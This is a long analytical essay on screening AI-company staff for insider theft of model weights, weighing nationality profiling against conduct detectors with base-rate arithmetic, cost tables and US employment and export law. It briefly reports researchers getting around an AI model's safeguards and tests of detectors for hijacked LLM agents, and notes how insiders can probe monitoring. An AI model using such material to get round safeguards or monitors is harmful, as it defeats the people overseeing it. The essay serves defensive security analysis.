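Before any screening, the odds that an employee is an insider are 1 to 999. Citizenship of C is four times as common among insiders (60 percent) as among honest staff (15 percent), so it raises the odds to 4 to 999. A conduct alert is 80 times as common among insiders, so on its own it raises the odds to 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12. For an alert to be right half the time, it would have to be 999 times as common among insiders. A detector that caught 80 percent of insiders would meet that standard only if it flagged no more than four honest people a year.

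### Using citizenship to sort the alerts

The company could also combine the two signs. If they are independent, the detector catches 80 percent of insiders and flags 1 percent of honest people, whatever their citizenship. Among the citizens of C, it would flag on average 2.4 insiders and 7.5 honest people, a precision of 24 percent. Among everyone else, it would flag on average 1.6 insiders and 42.5 honest people, a precision of 4 percent.

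Supporters of nationality rules are right that citizenship is useful information in this example. If investigators had time for only ten cases, they would find 2.4 insiders on average by starting with the citizens of C, and 0.7 by picking ten alerts at random. But three out of four flagged citizens of C would be honest, and a company that closed the other alerts unread would miss 1.6 insiders.

The result also assumes that the detector's error rates don't depend on citizenship. Suppose the detector adds points for foreign travel or foreign messaging apps and so flags 3 percent of honest citizens of C instead of 1 percent. Precision for that group falls from 24 to 10 percent. If the detector flagged 8.5 percent of honest citizens of C, an alert about a citizen of C would be no more likely to be real than one about anyone else.

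Other signs could sort the alerts better than citizenship does. Many of the thieves in Carnegie Mellon's case files took material shortly before leaving. Suppose 60 percent of insiders resign within two months of an alert, compared with 2 percent of honest staff. The people who resigned after an alert would then include 2.4 insiders and one honest person, so about 70 percent of them would be insiders. That catches as many insiders as sorting by citizenship, with far fewer false accusations, although the company might have to wait two months for a resignation.

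### What happens when the assumptions change

| Screen | Insiders flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens of C | 3 | 747 | 0.4% |
| All citizens of C, if they are no riskier than others | 0.75 | 749 | 0.1% |
| Conduct detector, 80% sensitivity | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Conduct detector, 20% sensitivity | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Conduct detector with a 1% false-positive rate every month | 4 | 568 | 0.7% |
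| Conduct alert and citizenship of C | 2.4 | 7.5 | 24% |
| Conduct alert or citizenship of C | 4.6 | 789 | 0.6% |

If the detector catches only 20 percent of insiders, the nationality screen catches three times as many, but it also flags 15 times as many honest people. A detector that reads only a sample of employees' activity could easily be this weak. A company with such a detector has good reason to look for a better method, though not necessarily a nationality screen.

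If citizens of C are no riskier than anyone else, flagging them all is no better than picking 750 names at random, and knowing someone's citizenship adds nothing to a conduct alert.

How often the detector runs matters as much as how accurate it is. If a vendor's advertised false-positive rate of 1 percent is monthly, the chance of flagging a given honest employee at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. The detector would then flag 568 honest people a year, with precision almost as low as the nationality screen's. Keeping the yearly rate at 1 percent would require a monthly rate of about 0.08 percent.

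Waiting for two monthly alarms before investigating would cut the number of honest people the company flags to about 31, and it would still catch about 90 percent of insiders who kept copying for three months. But it would catch about 8 percent of thieves who took everything in one night, because they would trigger the second alarm only by chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes how requiring more matching signs generally cuts false positives very quickly, but sensitivity also falls quickly once the requirement exceeds the number of signs a real target usually shows. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes similar rules, which use waiting times to avoid either acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

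Requiring more evidence does not always reduce false alarms. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a company that plants decoys and watches who interacts with them. In one version, malicious insiders first touch a decoy at a rate of 0.5 and honest employees at 0.3. If the company must catch 99 percent of malicious insiders, the best version that waits for two stages of evidence falsely flags an honest employee with a probability of 0.74. At the invented company, that would mean flagging about 3,700 honest people. Waiting for a third stage makes false alarms even more likely, because the company has to plant more decoys to keep catching 99 percent. The result depends heavily on how often employees touch decoys, and real employees may do so much less often.

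### Computer alarms and polygraphs

Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example was a hypothetical network with a couple of dozen users that produced a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affected ten records each, so 20 of the million records were signs of an attack.

If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58 percent would be real. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching a larger share of intrusions.

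Axelsson also drew on studies of operators at power stations, in paper mills and on ships, which suggested that most of them stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. At the invented company, about 93 percent of the conduct alerts are false.

Real security teams see more extreme numbers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent, or between two and 13 a day, were real attacks. Another 27 percent were failed attempts. About half correctly flagged activity that turned out to have a business reason, like Ana Duarte's backup before her laptop change. Maintainers often respond by adding exceptions to the detection rules, and these tend to accumulate. An insider who learned of one could use it to avoid detection.

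The US government faced the same problem with lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council assessed their use on staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. Its example had 10,000 employees, including ten spies, the same base rate as in the invented company. The council assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It considered this more accurate than real polygraphs could be.

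| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. It found that the share of guilty people among those tested affected the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy or the strictness of its setting. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, and a less accurate polygraph were set to catch half of them, about 81 percent of those who failed would be guilty. If one person in 1,000 were guilty, the figure for the same test would be about 0.4 percent. The council warned that false alarms could also harm security, because agencies could lose good staff and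 put off applicants.

Some evidence also suggested that truthful members of stigmatized groups may react to a polygraph as liars do. If so, polygraph results and nationality are not independent, and combining them as if they were would count the same suspicion twice.

AI has not removed the problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software for detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored 0.879 on a similar accuracy scale. When one run in 50 was an attack, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At one in 1,000, an estimated 0.4 percent of its alerts would be true, the same share as when all 750 citizens of C are flagged. Several detectors also raised more false alarms on harmless activity that resembled an attack than on ordinary activity.

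Two models with the same summary score can escalate very different numbers of people. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on simulated insider threats. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their verdicts, but DeepSeek escalated three people and Llama escalated 41. The study described Llama's output as too noisy to be usable.

Precision can be higher when a system starts with stronger grounds for suspicion. Microsoft tested a system that looks for missed threats related to existing security incidents, and *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80 percent of 1,088 alerts correct. The incidents came from many kinds of attack, and only some customers graded alerts, so the figure is weak evidence about insiders. But the base rate of threats is much higher inside a known incident than across a whole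 workforce.

For the same reason, companies should treat an alert as the start of an investigation. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they can follow it with a better one, and the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. An investigator can follow up a conduct alert by reading the logs, checking where the files went and seeing whether the employee has done this before. Suppose that review clears 90 percent of honest people and 10 percent of insiders. It leaves 3.6 insiders and five honest people, so 42 percent of those still under suspicion are insiders. A nationality flag gives an investigator no event to check, so the follow-up would have to be vetting the person's ties or searching their records for anything suspicious.

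### What each mistake costs

Whether an alarm is worth investigating depends on more than precision. A company might reasonably pursue alerts that are wrong 99 times in 100 if investigations are cheap and a missed theft would be ruinous.

BetaNews' *Enterprises spend 11 hours on resolving each security alert* reports a vendor-sponsored survey of 370 technology and security managers, which found that a critical identity or access alert takes 11 hours of staff time. At an assumed $150 an hour, an investigation costs $1,650. If one honest employee in 50 quits after an investigation and a replacement costs $500,000, that adds an average of $10,000, so each false alert costs $11,650. We also assume that investigators stop half of the insiders they look into, since some will already have finished.

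| Policy | Yearly cost | Thefts prevented | Cost per theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every conduct alert | $590,000 | 2 | $290,000 |
| Investigate only alerts about citizens of C | $91,000 | 1.2 | $76,000 |
| Investigate only the other alerts | $498,000 | 0.8 | $620,000 |
| Investigate every citizen of C, without an alert | $8.7 million | 1.5 | $5.8 million |
| Replace every citizen of C | $375 million | 2.65 | $142 million |

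The last column gives each policy's break-even point. A policy pays for itself if the average theft would cost the company more than that amount. In the last row, replacement prevents 2.65 thefts rather than three because some of the 750 new employees would themselves be insiders.

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey sponsored by the security vendor DTEX, estimates that an average malicious-insider incident costs $742,125. At that cost, the company should investigate every conduct alert, whether or not it concerns a citizen of C, but it would lose money by investigating every citizen of C. Sorting the alerts by citizenship then affects only which ones investigators read first, and a company that can afford more investigators gains little from it.

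A theft of model weights could cost far more, but the survey gives no estimate for one. If it costs $10 billion, as assumed earlier in Lin Yue's case, and 1.4 percent of insiders would otherwise take the weights, the average theft costs more than $140 million. Even replacing every citizen of C would then break even. Supporters of exclusion can fairly point out that very large losses justify very expensive precautions.

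The calculation changes when the company can choose among precautions. For a job that gives access to the weights, the break-even point is:

difference in risk = cost of replacing the person / (loss × chance that the theft succeeds)

If a lone insider would certainly succeed, the company should replace an employee who is riskier than the alternative by more than one in 20,000. If the company first requires two-person approval, which cuts the chance of success to 1 percent, the difference must exceed one in 200, or 0.5 percentage points. The assumed difference between citizens of C and others is 0.35 percentage points, so excluding them is no longer worth the cost. It would be worth the cost if the company could move the person to another job for $50,000 instead of replacing them, because the necessary difference would fall to 0.05 percentage points. If citizens of C are no riskier than others,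 excluding them is not worth any cost.

### How much more often to check a riskier group

A company can also check some people more often than others instead of flagging or excluding a whole group. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, showed that under certain assumptions, checking people in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring the risk entirely. An example is checking citizens of C 8.5 times as often if they are 8.5 times as risky.

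Suppose the company can closely check 100 employees a month, chosen by lottery, and that a check always exposes an insider. If an employee's chance of being picked each month is q, the average wait is 1/q months. Averaging over everyone who might be the insider gives:

average wait = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i is the insider, and qᵢ is that person's chance of a check. The company wants the shortest wait for a fixed number of checks. A small increase in qᵢ shortens the wait by pᵢ/qᵢ² per unit of increase. The best plan makes this gain equal for everyone, because otherwise moving a check from one person to another would shorten the wait. So qᵢ must be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The square root of 8.5 is about 2.9, so the company should check citizens of C about three times as often as others.

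| Method | Monthly chance, citizens of C | Monthly chance, others | Average wait | Average wait if the groups are equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 2% | 2% | 50 months | 50 months |
| 8.5 times the chance for C | 8% | 0.9% | 50 months | 92 months |
| About 3 times the chance for C | 4.5% | 1.6% | 39 months | 58 months |

Checking people in proportion to risk wastes effort by repeatedly examining the same honest citizens of C. If the company is wrong about the risk, heavy profiling nearly doubles the wait, while the square-root rule lengthens it by about a sixth (last column).

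Press assumed that there is one culprit, that the company knows everyone's risk exactly, and that each round of checks ignores who has already passed. An airport may have to ignore who has passed, but a company can keep a list. Press acknowledges in the preprint that an "authoritarian" strategy, which checks each person once in order of risk, is faster. At the invented company, checking all the citizens of C before everyone else would expose the average insider in about 14 months, compared with 25 months in random order. But a list records only who was honest on the day of the check. Someone like Lin could pass in March and receive a threat in April, which is a reason to keep checking people at random.

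The statistician Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had minimized the wrong quantity. When there is only one chance to stop someone, the goal is to make escape less likely, and the best plan is to check the riskiest people first. In Meng's example, with 880 people and 220 checks, the culprit escaped 75 percent of the time when everyone was equally likely to be checked, 34 percent under the square-root rule and 15 percent when the riskiest people were checked first.

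The objection matters for model weights, because a thief could take them in one attempt. If the company could make only 750 checks before the theft, it would catch 15 percent of insiders by picking at random, 25 percent with the square-root rule and 60 percent by checking every citizen of C. Press's formula fits a slow leak of documents better, since the company has many chances to notice it. But few people need to handle raw weights, and a company that can check all of them doesn't need to decide whom to check first.

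### When recruiters know the rule

All of these figures assume that screening doesn't change who the insiders are. But if a foreign intelligence service knows that a company watches citizens of C, it can recruit someone else.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, studied a computer system that selected airline passengers for extra searches. Passengers could tell when the system had flagged them, so a terrorist group could send members on harmless flights, find one whom the system consistently did not flag, and use that person for the attack.

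In their example, the airport could search 8 percent of passengers closely. They assumed a close search would catch 75 percent of attackers and an ordinary one 25 percent. If the airport chose passengers at random, it would stop 29 percent of attackers. If it chose 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, it would stop only 26 percent of attackers who knew the profile would ignore them. In their simulations, a member of the group who had passed about four times without being flagged was more likely to get through under profiling than under random searches.

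The same numbers apply to the invented company. Suppose it closely examines 400 employees, 300 citizens of C and 100 from the rest of the staff, and that ordinary monitoring catches only 25 percent of insiders.

| Insiders who are citizens of C | Caught with the profile | Caught with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 37% | 29% |
| 1 of 5 | 30% | 29% |
| None | 26% | 29% |

The profile does worse than random selection only when citizens of C make up less than 15 percent of insiders, their share of the staff. Supporters of profiling can point out that recruiters would have to move almost entirely to other groups before this happened, and that the loss is three percentage points while the gain was more than eight. The damage is greater if the company relies on the profile more heavily. If it investigates only the conduct alerts about citizens of C and all five insiders come from elsewhere,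 it will catch none of them.

A nationality rule would still reach an engineer who steals files for a start-up, because that person cannot choose a different nationality. Recruiters, however, could turn to people the rule ignores, and they would not need harmless test runs to learn who those people are. China already has plenty of experience with such recruits, since 65 of the 276 people whom Nowrasteh counted as its spies were born in the United States.

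Insiders can also test systems that monitor conduct. An employee could send a few harmless files to a personal account and see whether anyone follows up. A company can make such tests less informative by reviewing some activity at random and not reacting visibly to every alert.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, thought *Carnival Booth* was too pessimistic because it assumed that the group had an unlimited supply of members whom the system would judge separately. A spy service has fewer options inside one AI company, because it must win over a current employee or get a candidate hired.

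Probing can also discourage an attacker. Martonosi and Barnett imagined a terrorist who would attack only with at least a 25 percent chance of success. Without a test flight, the attack would succeed 41 percent of the time. With one, the system had a 60 percent chance of flagging the terrorist, who would then give up, so the overall chance of success fell to 32 percent. An insider with a career and a family to lose might be just as cautious, although someone acting under threat might not feel free to stop.

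In their model, a small improvement in the basic screening of everyone helped more than an equal improvement in the profile. Suppose ordinary monitoring at the invented company caught 40 percent of insiders instead of 25 percent. With random selection, the company would then catch 43 percent overall. Even with the profile still in place and every insider recruited from outside C, it would catch 41 percent, more than it caught with the profile before the recruiters adapted.

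## What US law allows an employer to do

A company that prioritizes alerts about citizens of one country may find more insiders with the same number of investigators, but it may also break the law. US statutes distinguish between birthplace, citizenship and immigration status, and some of these laws apply to hiring but not to daily assignments. A rule that is legal for a visa holder can therefore be illegal for a green-card holder in the same job.

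### National origin and the security exception

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids most private employers with 15 or more staff from disadvantaging people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, applies the ban to hiring, assignments, promotion, discipline and dismissal (EEOC, 2016). That guidance remains in effect, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. The ban covers discrimination based on the country a worker's ancestors or spouse came from.

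A company that vets applicants for foreign ties discriminates by association if it rejects a woman because her husband is Chinese. It has a better defense if it asks how a foreign government could threaten the husband, and asks the same about applicants' relatives in every country where such threats are realistic.

Title VII has a narrow exception for national security. An employer may refuse to hire or may dismiss someone for failing to meet a requirement "imposed in the interest of the national security of the United States" under a federal security program based on a statute or executive order. The exception covers jobs that require a government clearance, and the EEOC cannot question the government's decision to deny one. A company's own security policy does not fall under the exception, even if the company wrote it after receiving the letter from Senators Grassley and Banks.

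An employer breaks the law if national origin was one motive for a decision, even if there were other motives. The worker cannot get back pay or damages, however, if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. If a company sorts alerts by citizenship, an employee who lost access after an investigation could argue that the investigation began because of where they came from, even if the alert was accurate.

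### Citizenship after Espinoza

In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Title VII, which bans job discrimination by national origin, does not stop an employer from requiring US citizenship. Farah had a policy against employing foreigners, and in 1969 it turned down Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, for a job as a seamstress. The majority held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. The federal government had long required citizenship for its own jobs, and the majority did not believe Congress meant to forbid private employers to do the same. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that Farah's rule favored people born in the United States because they are citizens from birth.

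Farah refused to hire foreigners from any country. More than 96 percent of its San Antonio staff had Mexican ancestry, so the majority saw no sign of bias against Mexicans. A ban on Chinese citizens is different because it singles out one country. The majority wrote that an employer could not hire foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background while refusing those of Mexican or Spanish ancestry, or use a citizenship test as a pretext for national-origin discrimination.

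A company that hires French and Indian citizens but no Chinese citizens comes close to that forbidden example. It could answer that it objects only to Chinese citizenship, because it also hires US citizens born in China, such as Chen, the hypothetical engineer with a father in Chengdu. *Espinoza* does not settle whether that answer would work. But nearly everyone the company excluded would be of Chinese origin, and the EEOC treats a citizenship rule with that effect as national-origin discrimination. A company has a stronger legal position under Title VII if it refuses all foreign citizens than if it refuses only Chinese citizens.

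Congress closed part of this gap in 1986. Section 1324b of the immigration law, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bars employers with more than three staff from firing or refusing to hire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. The term covers US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders, but not engineers on temporary work visas. Green-card holders lose this protection if they do not apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years as permanent residents.

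An employer may still require citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. It may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen, but that does not allow it to reject every green-card holder without comparing qualifications.

Section 1324b covers hiring, dismissal and paid recruitment. Its list of forbidden acts doesn't include restricting an employee's assignments, although a judge who finds a violation can order the company to lift such restrictions. Fines for a first order were originally $250 to $2,000 per person and have since been adjusted for inflation. A judge can also order back pay.

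### Section 1981 and California's discrimination law

Section 1981, a civil-rights statute passed after the Civil War, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens." In *Espinoza*, the Supreme Court left open whether the statute protects a foreigner whom an employer refuses to hire for lack of citizenship. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Court held that the statute bars discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. A Chinese American employee could therefore sue under it if the company watched them because of their ancestry.

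In *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 1981 forbids employers to discriminate against US citizens in favor of visa holders. A foreign citizen in California could try to use the same reasoning to challenge a preference for US citizens. Section 1981, unlike Title VII, does not cap damages, so a large company may worry about it more.

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to employers with at least five employees and covers both national origin and ancestry. It makes an exception for security regulations set by the United States or California. As under Title VII, a company's own security rules do not qualify for the exception.

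### When an employee needs an export license

Export law gives an AI company its clearest legal reason to treat staff differently by nationality. When the deemed-export rule requires a license for a foreign employee, the company cannot share the technology with that person until it has the license.

US commercial and arms-export rules determine a person's country differently. Under the commercial rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The arms-export rules count every country where the person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If Xuechen Li, the Chinese engineer who left xAI, is a permanent resident of Canada as he says, showing him controlled commercial technology would count as an export to Canada, and showing him military technical data would count as an export to both Canada and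 China.

The commercial rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Letting a visa holder run a program is therefore different from showing them how it works. AI models complicate this distinction because their answers can contain controlled technology. As Just Security points out, someone who tests whether an unreleased model will help build a weapon may receive controlled information even if the model is not controlled. The short-lived June 2026 order on two Anthropic models was unusual because it required a license for access to the models themselves.

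License exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so a company must apply for a separate license for each person and submit a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted.

Green-card holders need no license to see controlled technology because they do not count as foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt all of them, whether or not section 1324b protects them. Those who miss the deadline to apply for citizenship can therefore see the technology but have no federal protection against citizenship discrimination in hiring.

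| Engineer | May need an export license | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring under section 1324b | Protected from national-origin discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a temporary work visa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recent green-card holder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Green-card holder who missed the deadline to seek citizenship | No | No | Yes |
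| US citizen born abroad | No | Yes | Yes |

### Employers who misused the export rules

In a fact sheet for employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the Justice Department rejected companies' frequent reading of export law as a reason to hire only citizens. It advises companies to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, to tell workers why they are asking, and to keep the check separate from Form I-9, which every US employer uses to record that a new hire may work.

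General Motors combined its export-control checks with its checks that new hires could legally work. From at least July 2019 until May 2021, it made newly hired foreigners show particular documents to prove they could work, according to the Justice Department. Until at least September 2021, it also required green-card holders, who needed no export license, to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start. In 2023 GM agreed to pay $365,000, separate the checks and accept monitoring. The Justice Department announced an earlier settlement in which Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 and agreed to remove citizenship requirements from its job advertisements.

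The Justice Department's largest claim of this kind never reached a ruling on its merits. In August 2023 the department sued SpaceX for refusing to consider hiring refugees and people granted asylum between September 2018 and May 2022. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

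SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative law judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). After the change of administration, the Justice Department asked to drop its complaint. A judge dismissed it with prejudice on February 24, 2025, so the department cannot bring the same claims again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). A federal court then dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot. No court decided whether SpaceX had misread export law, and the statute has not changed.

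The department now uses the same statute mainly to protect American workers. In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle claims that they had favored visa holders, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. The claims concerned fewer than ten jobs through which the companies were sponsoring foreign staff for green cards, a process that requires employers to look for qualified Americans first. Investigators found that OpenAI had left the jobs off its careers website, required paper applications by post and advertised on the radio late at night. The companies denied the allegations, HR Dive reported.

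An AI company therefore must not favor visa holders over Americans, and it must not reject green-card holders for being foreign. Neglecting the second duty still carries legal risk, though it may seem safer at present, because a rejected applicant who alleges deliberate discrimination can go directly to an administrative law judge if the department does not file a complaint within 120 days.

### Four decisions an AI company might face

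If the company refused to hire any Chinese citizen, the policy would probably be illegal. No federal statute or security program requires it, so the Title VII exception would not apply, and the company would have to rely on the doubtful argument that it objects only to citizenship, not national origin. Chinese citizens with recent green cards would also have a strong claim under section 1324b. Those on visas would not have that claim, but they could still sue for national origin discrimination under Title VII and California law.

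The company could instead refuse to hire anyone who needs a visa, whatever their country. Title VII allows that under *Espinoza*, and section 1324b does not protect visa holders. The policy still carries some legal risk under section 1981 and state law. The company would lose far more talent than it would by banning Chinese citizens, but the policy is easier to defend in court.

Barring a visa holder from one controlled project is the easiest of the four decisions to justify. If Ana Duarte, the Brazilian engineer, would need a license to see the project's technology, the company must keep her away from it until the license is granted. It should use the same test for everyone on the project, and apply for the license if it wants her there. If no license is required for Brazil, export law does not justify excluding her. If the company excluded her anyway but admitted a French colleague on the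 same kind of visa, she would have evidence of national-origin discrimination.

Now suppose Duarte has a green card and the company bars her from handling model weights because she is not a citizen. Export law cannot justify this, because it no longer treats her as a foreign person. If handling weights is a separate job, refusing to hire her for it would violate section 1324b unless a government contract or another legal rule required a citizen. The law is less clear if she already works there and the company only keeps that task from her, because section 1324b does not list assignments, and Title VII, which covers them, does not cover citizenship as such.

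A company might use that gap to let only US citizens, of any origin, access model weights, though it would still risk a claim under Section 1981. It could not exclude only green-card holders from Brazil or China, because that would be a decision based on national origin. Asking every candidate for weight access about foreign pressure would be easier to defend.

Monitoring only Chinese-born staff has the weakest legal basis. Birthplace is the clearest form of national origin, so *Espinoza* offers no defense, and many of the people watched would be US citizens. The Title VII security exception covers hiring, referral and dismissal under federal programs, not a private company's surveillance.

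Employees singled out for monitoring might struggle to prove harm if it was secret and had no consequences for them. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court required a worker challenging a transfer to show some harm to the terms of the job, but the harm did not have to be serious. Extra interviews, slower approval of access or a suspension would probably be enough. A company can avoid the problem by monitoring everyone with access to the model weights in the same way.

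### Neutral rules that fall mostly on one group

A company might ask everyone whether they have close family in China and exclude those who do. The rule doesn't mention national origin, but in the earlier example 92 percent of the people it excluded were born in China. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Under the EEOC's 2016 guidance, an employer must show that a rule with this effect is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

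The federal government has since retreated from that position. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, and a worker who objects must identify an alternative that works equally well and produces less unequal results.

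National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion did not amend Title VII or abolish private and state-law claims. An AI company in California should therefore still expect to justify its questions about family. It could justify them far more easily for 50 people who can move raw weights than for its whole workforce, and most easily if a "yes" answer leads to an inquiry rather than a rejection.

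The opinion does not protect an employer that deliberately chooses people by national origin. The EEOC's recent campaign against bias in favor of foreign workers rests on the principle that Title VII protects every national-origin group equally. The EEOC's *Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against The Law* rules out business excuses such as customer preference or a belief that one group works harder. A company that assumed Chinese staff were less loyal would be relying on the same kind of belief.

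### California's background-report law

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to help companies resist economic espionage, told senators in April 2026 that state law prevents proper vetting. *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026) mainly criticizes California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The act requires an employer that commissions a background report from an outside firm to tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Lyons argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

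The act allows a company to check anyone's foreign ties but makes it difficult to do so secretly. Secrecy would hardly matter in Lin Yue's case, since she already knows that her mother lives in Chengdu. But a planted agent could learn a good deal from a report that named the business partner investigators had noticed or the person who had warned them. Lyons's objection is therefore strongest when a report draws on confidential sources, and weak when it confirms degrees and former jobs.

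Companies can also interview candidates themselves without commissioning a report, although California generally requires an employer that collects public records for a hiring decision to share them with the candidate. The notice and permission rules do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects misconduct, so a company investigating an unexplained upload can act more discreetly than one making a routine check before hiring.

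Lyons wants Congress to override the act and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Lyons would also make counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks compulsory for every federal contractor and grant recipient. Just Security proposes suspending the state's procedural requirements only for defined sensitive AI roles. Someone applying to work on billing software could lose the right to see the report under Lyons's proposal, which has no limit by job, but not under Just Security's.

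Neither proposal mentions overriding national-origin discrimination laws, so a company could not use its new authority to check only Chinese candidates. Both would make it harder for candidates to correct mistakes in their reports. If Congress changes the rule, it could require employers to tell candidates which facts counted against them, but not how the employers learned those facts.

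## What each approach costs employees and companies

Even a lawful screen burdens the honest people it covers and the company that employs them. The closest thing to a trial of excluding foreign staff was in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic shut the models off worldwide, and the controls lasted 18 days.

### The June 2026 order

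Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was given only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to send either model abroad or give it to any foreign person in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

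The White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays New York Times reporting. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Managers' explanations to staff kept changing. Some employees heard that foreign companies might get access to the models, others that someone had found a serious security flaw. Nearly a week later, many still did not know the reason, and one asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

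Anthropic's engineers lost access to its newest models but could still use the others. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published how many employees lost access or how much research they had to delay. Customers lost the models too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of excluding foreign staff from those of the whole shutdown. A planned rule would also be less disruptive than this one, because employers would have time to check their staff's immigration status, give notice and reassign people, which they could not do in 90 minutes.

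The order doesn't show whether excluding foreign staff prevents theft. Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not because they suspected an employee. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. None of its published commitments concerned who works at the company. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement, "including deemed export," according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day.

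The order also created work for companies that only buy AI services. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. A bank with foreign analysts, for example, might have had to work out which of them were allowed to use its own software.

Other AI companies were alarmed because officials had already considered a broader restriction. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had floated barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites one person who knew about the early discussions and said the idea never reached a draft. After the Anthropic order, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told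 staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relies on The Information.

### How many people a broader rule could affect

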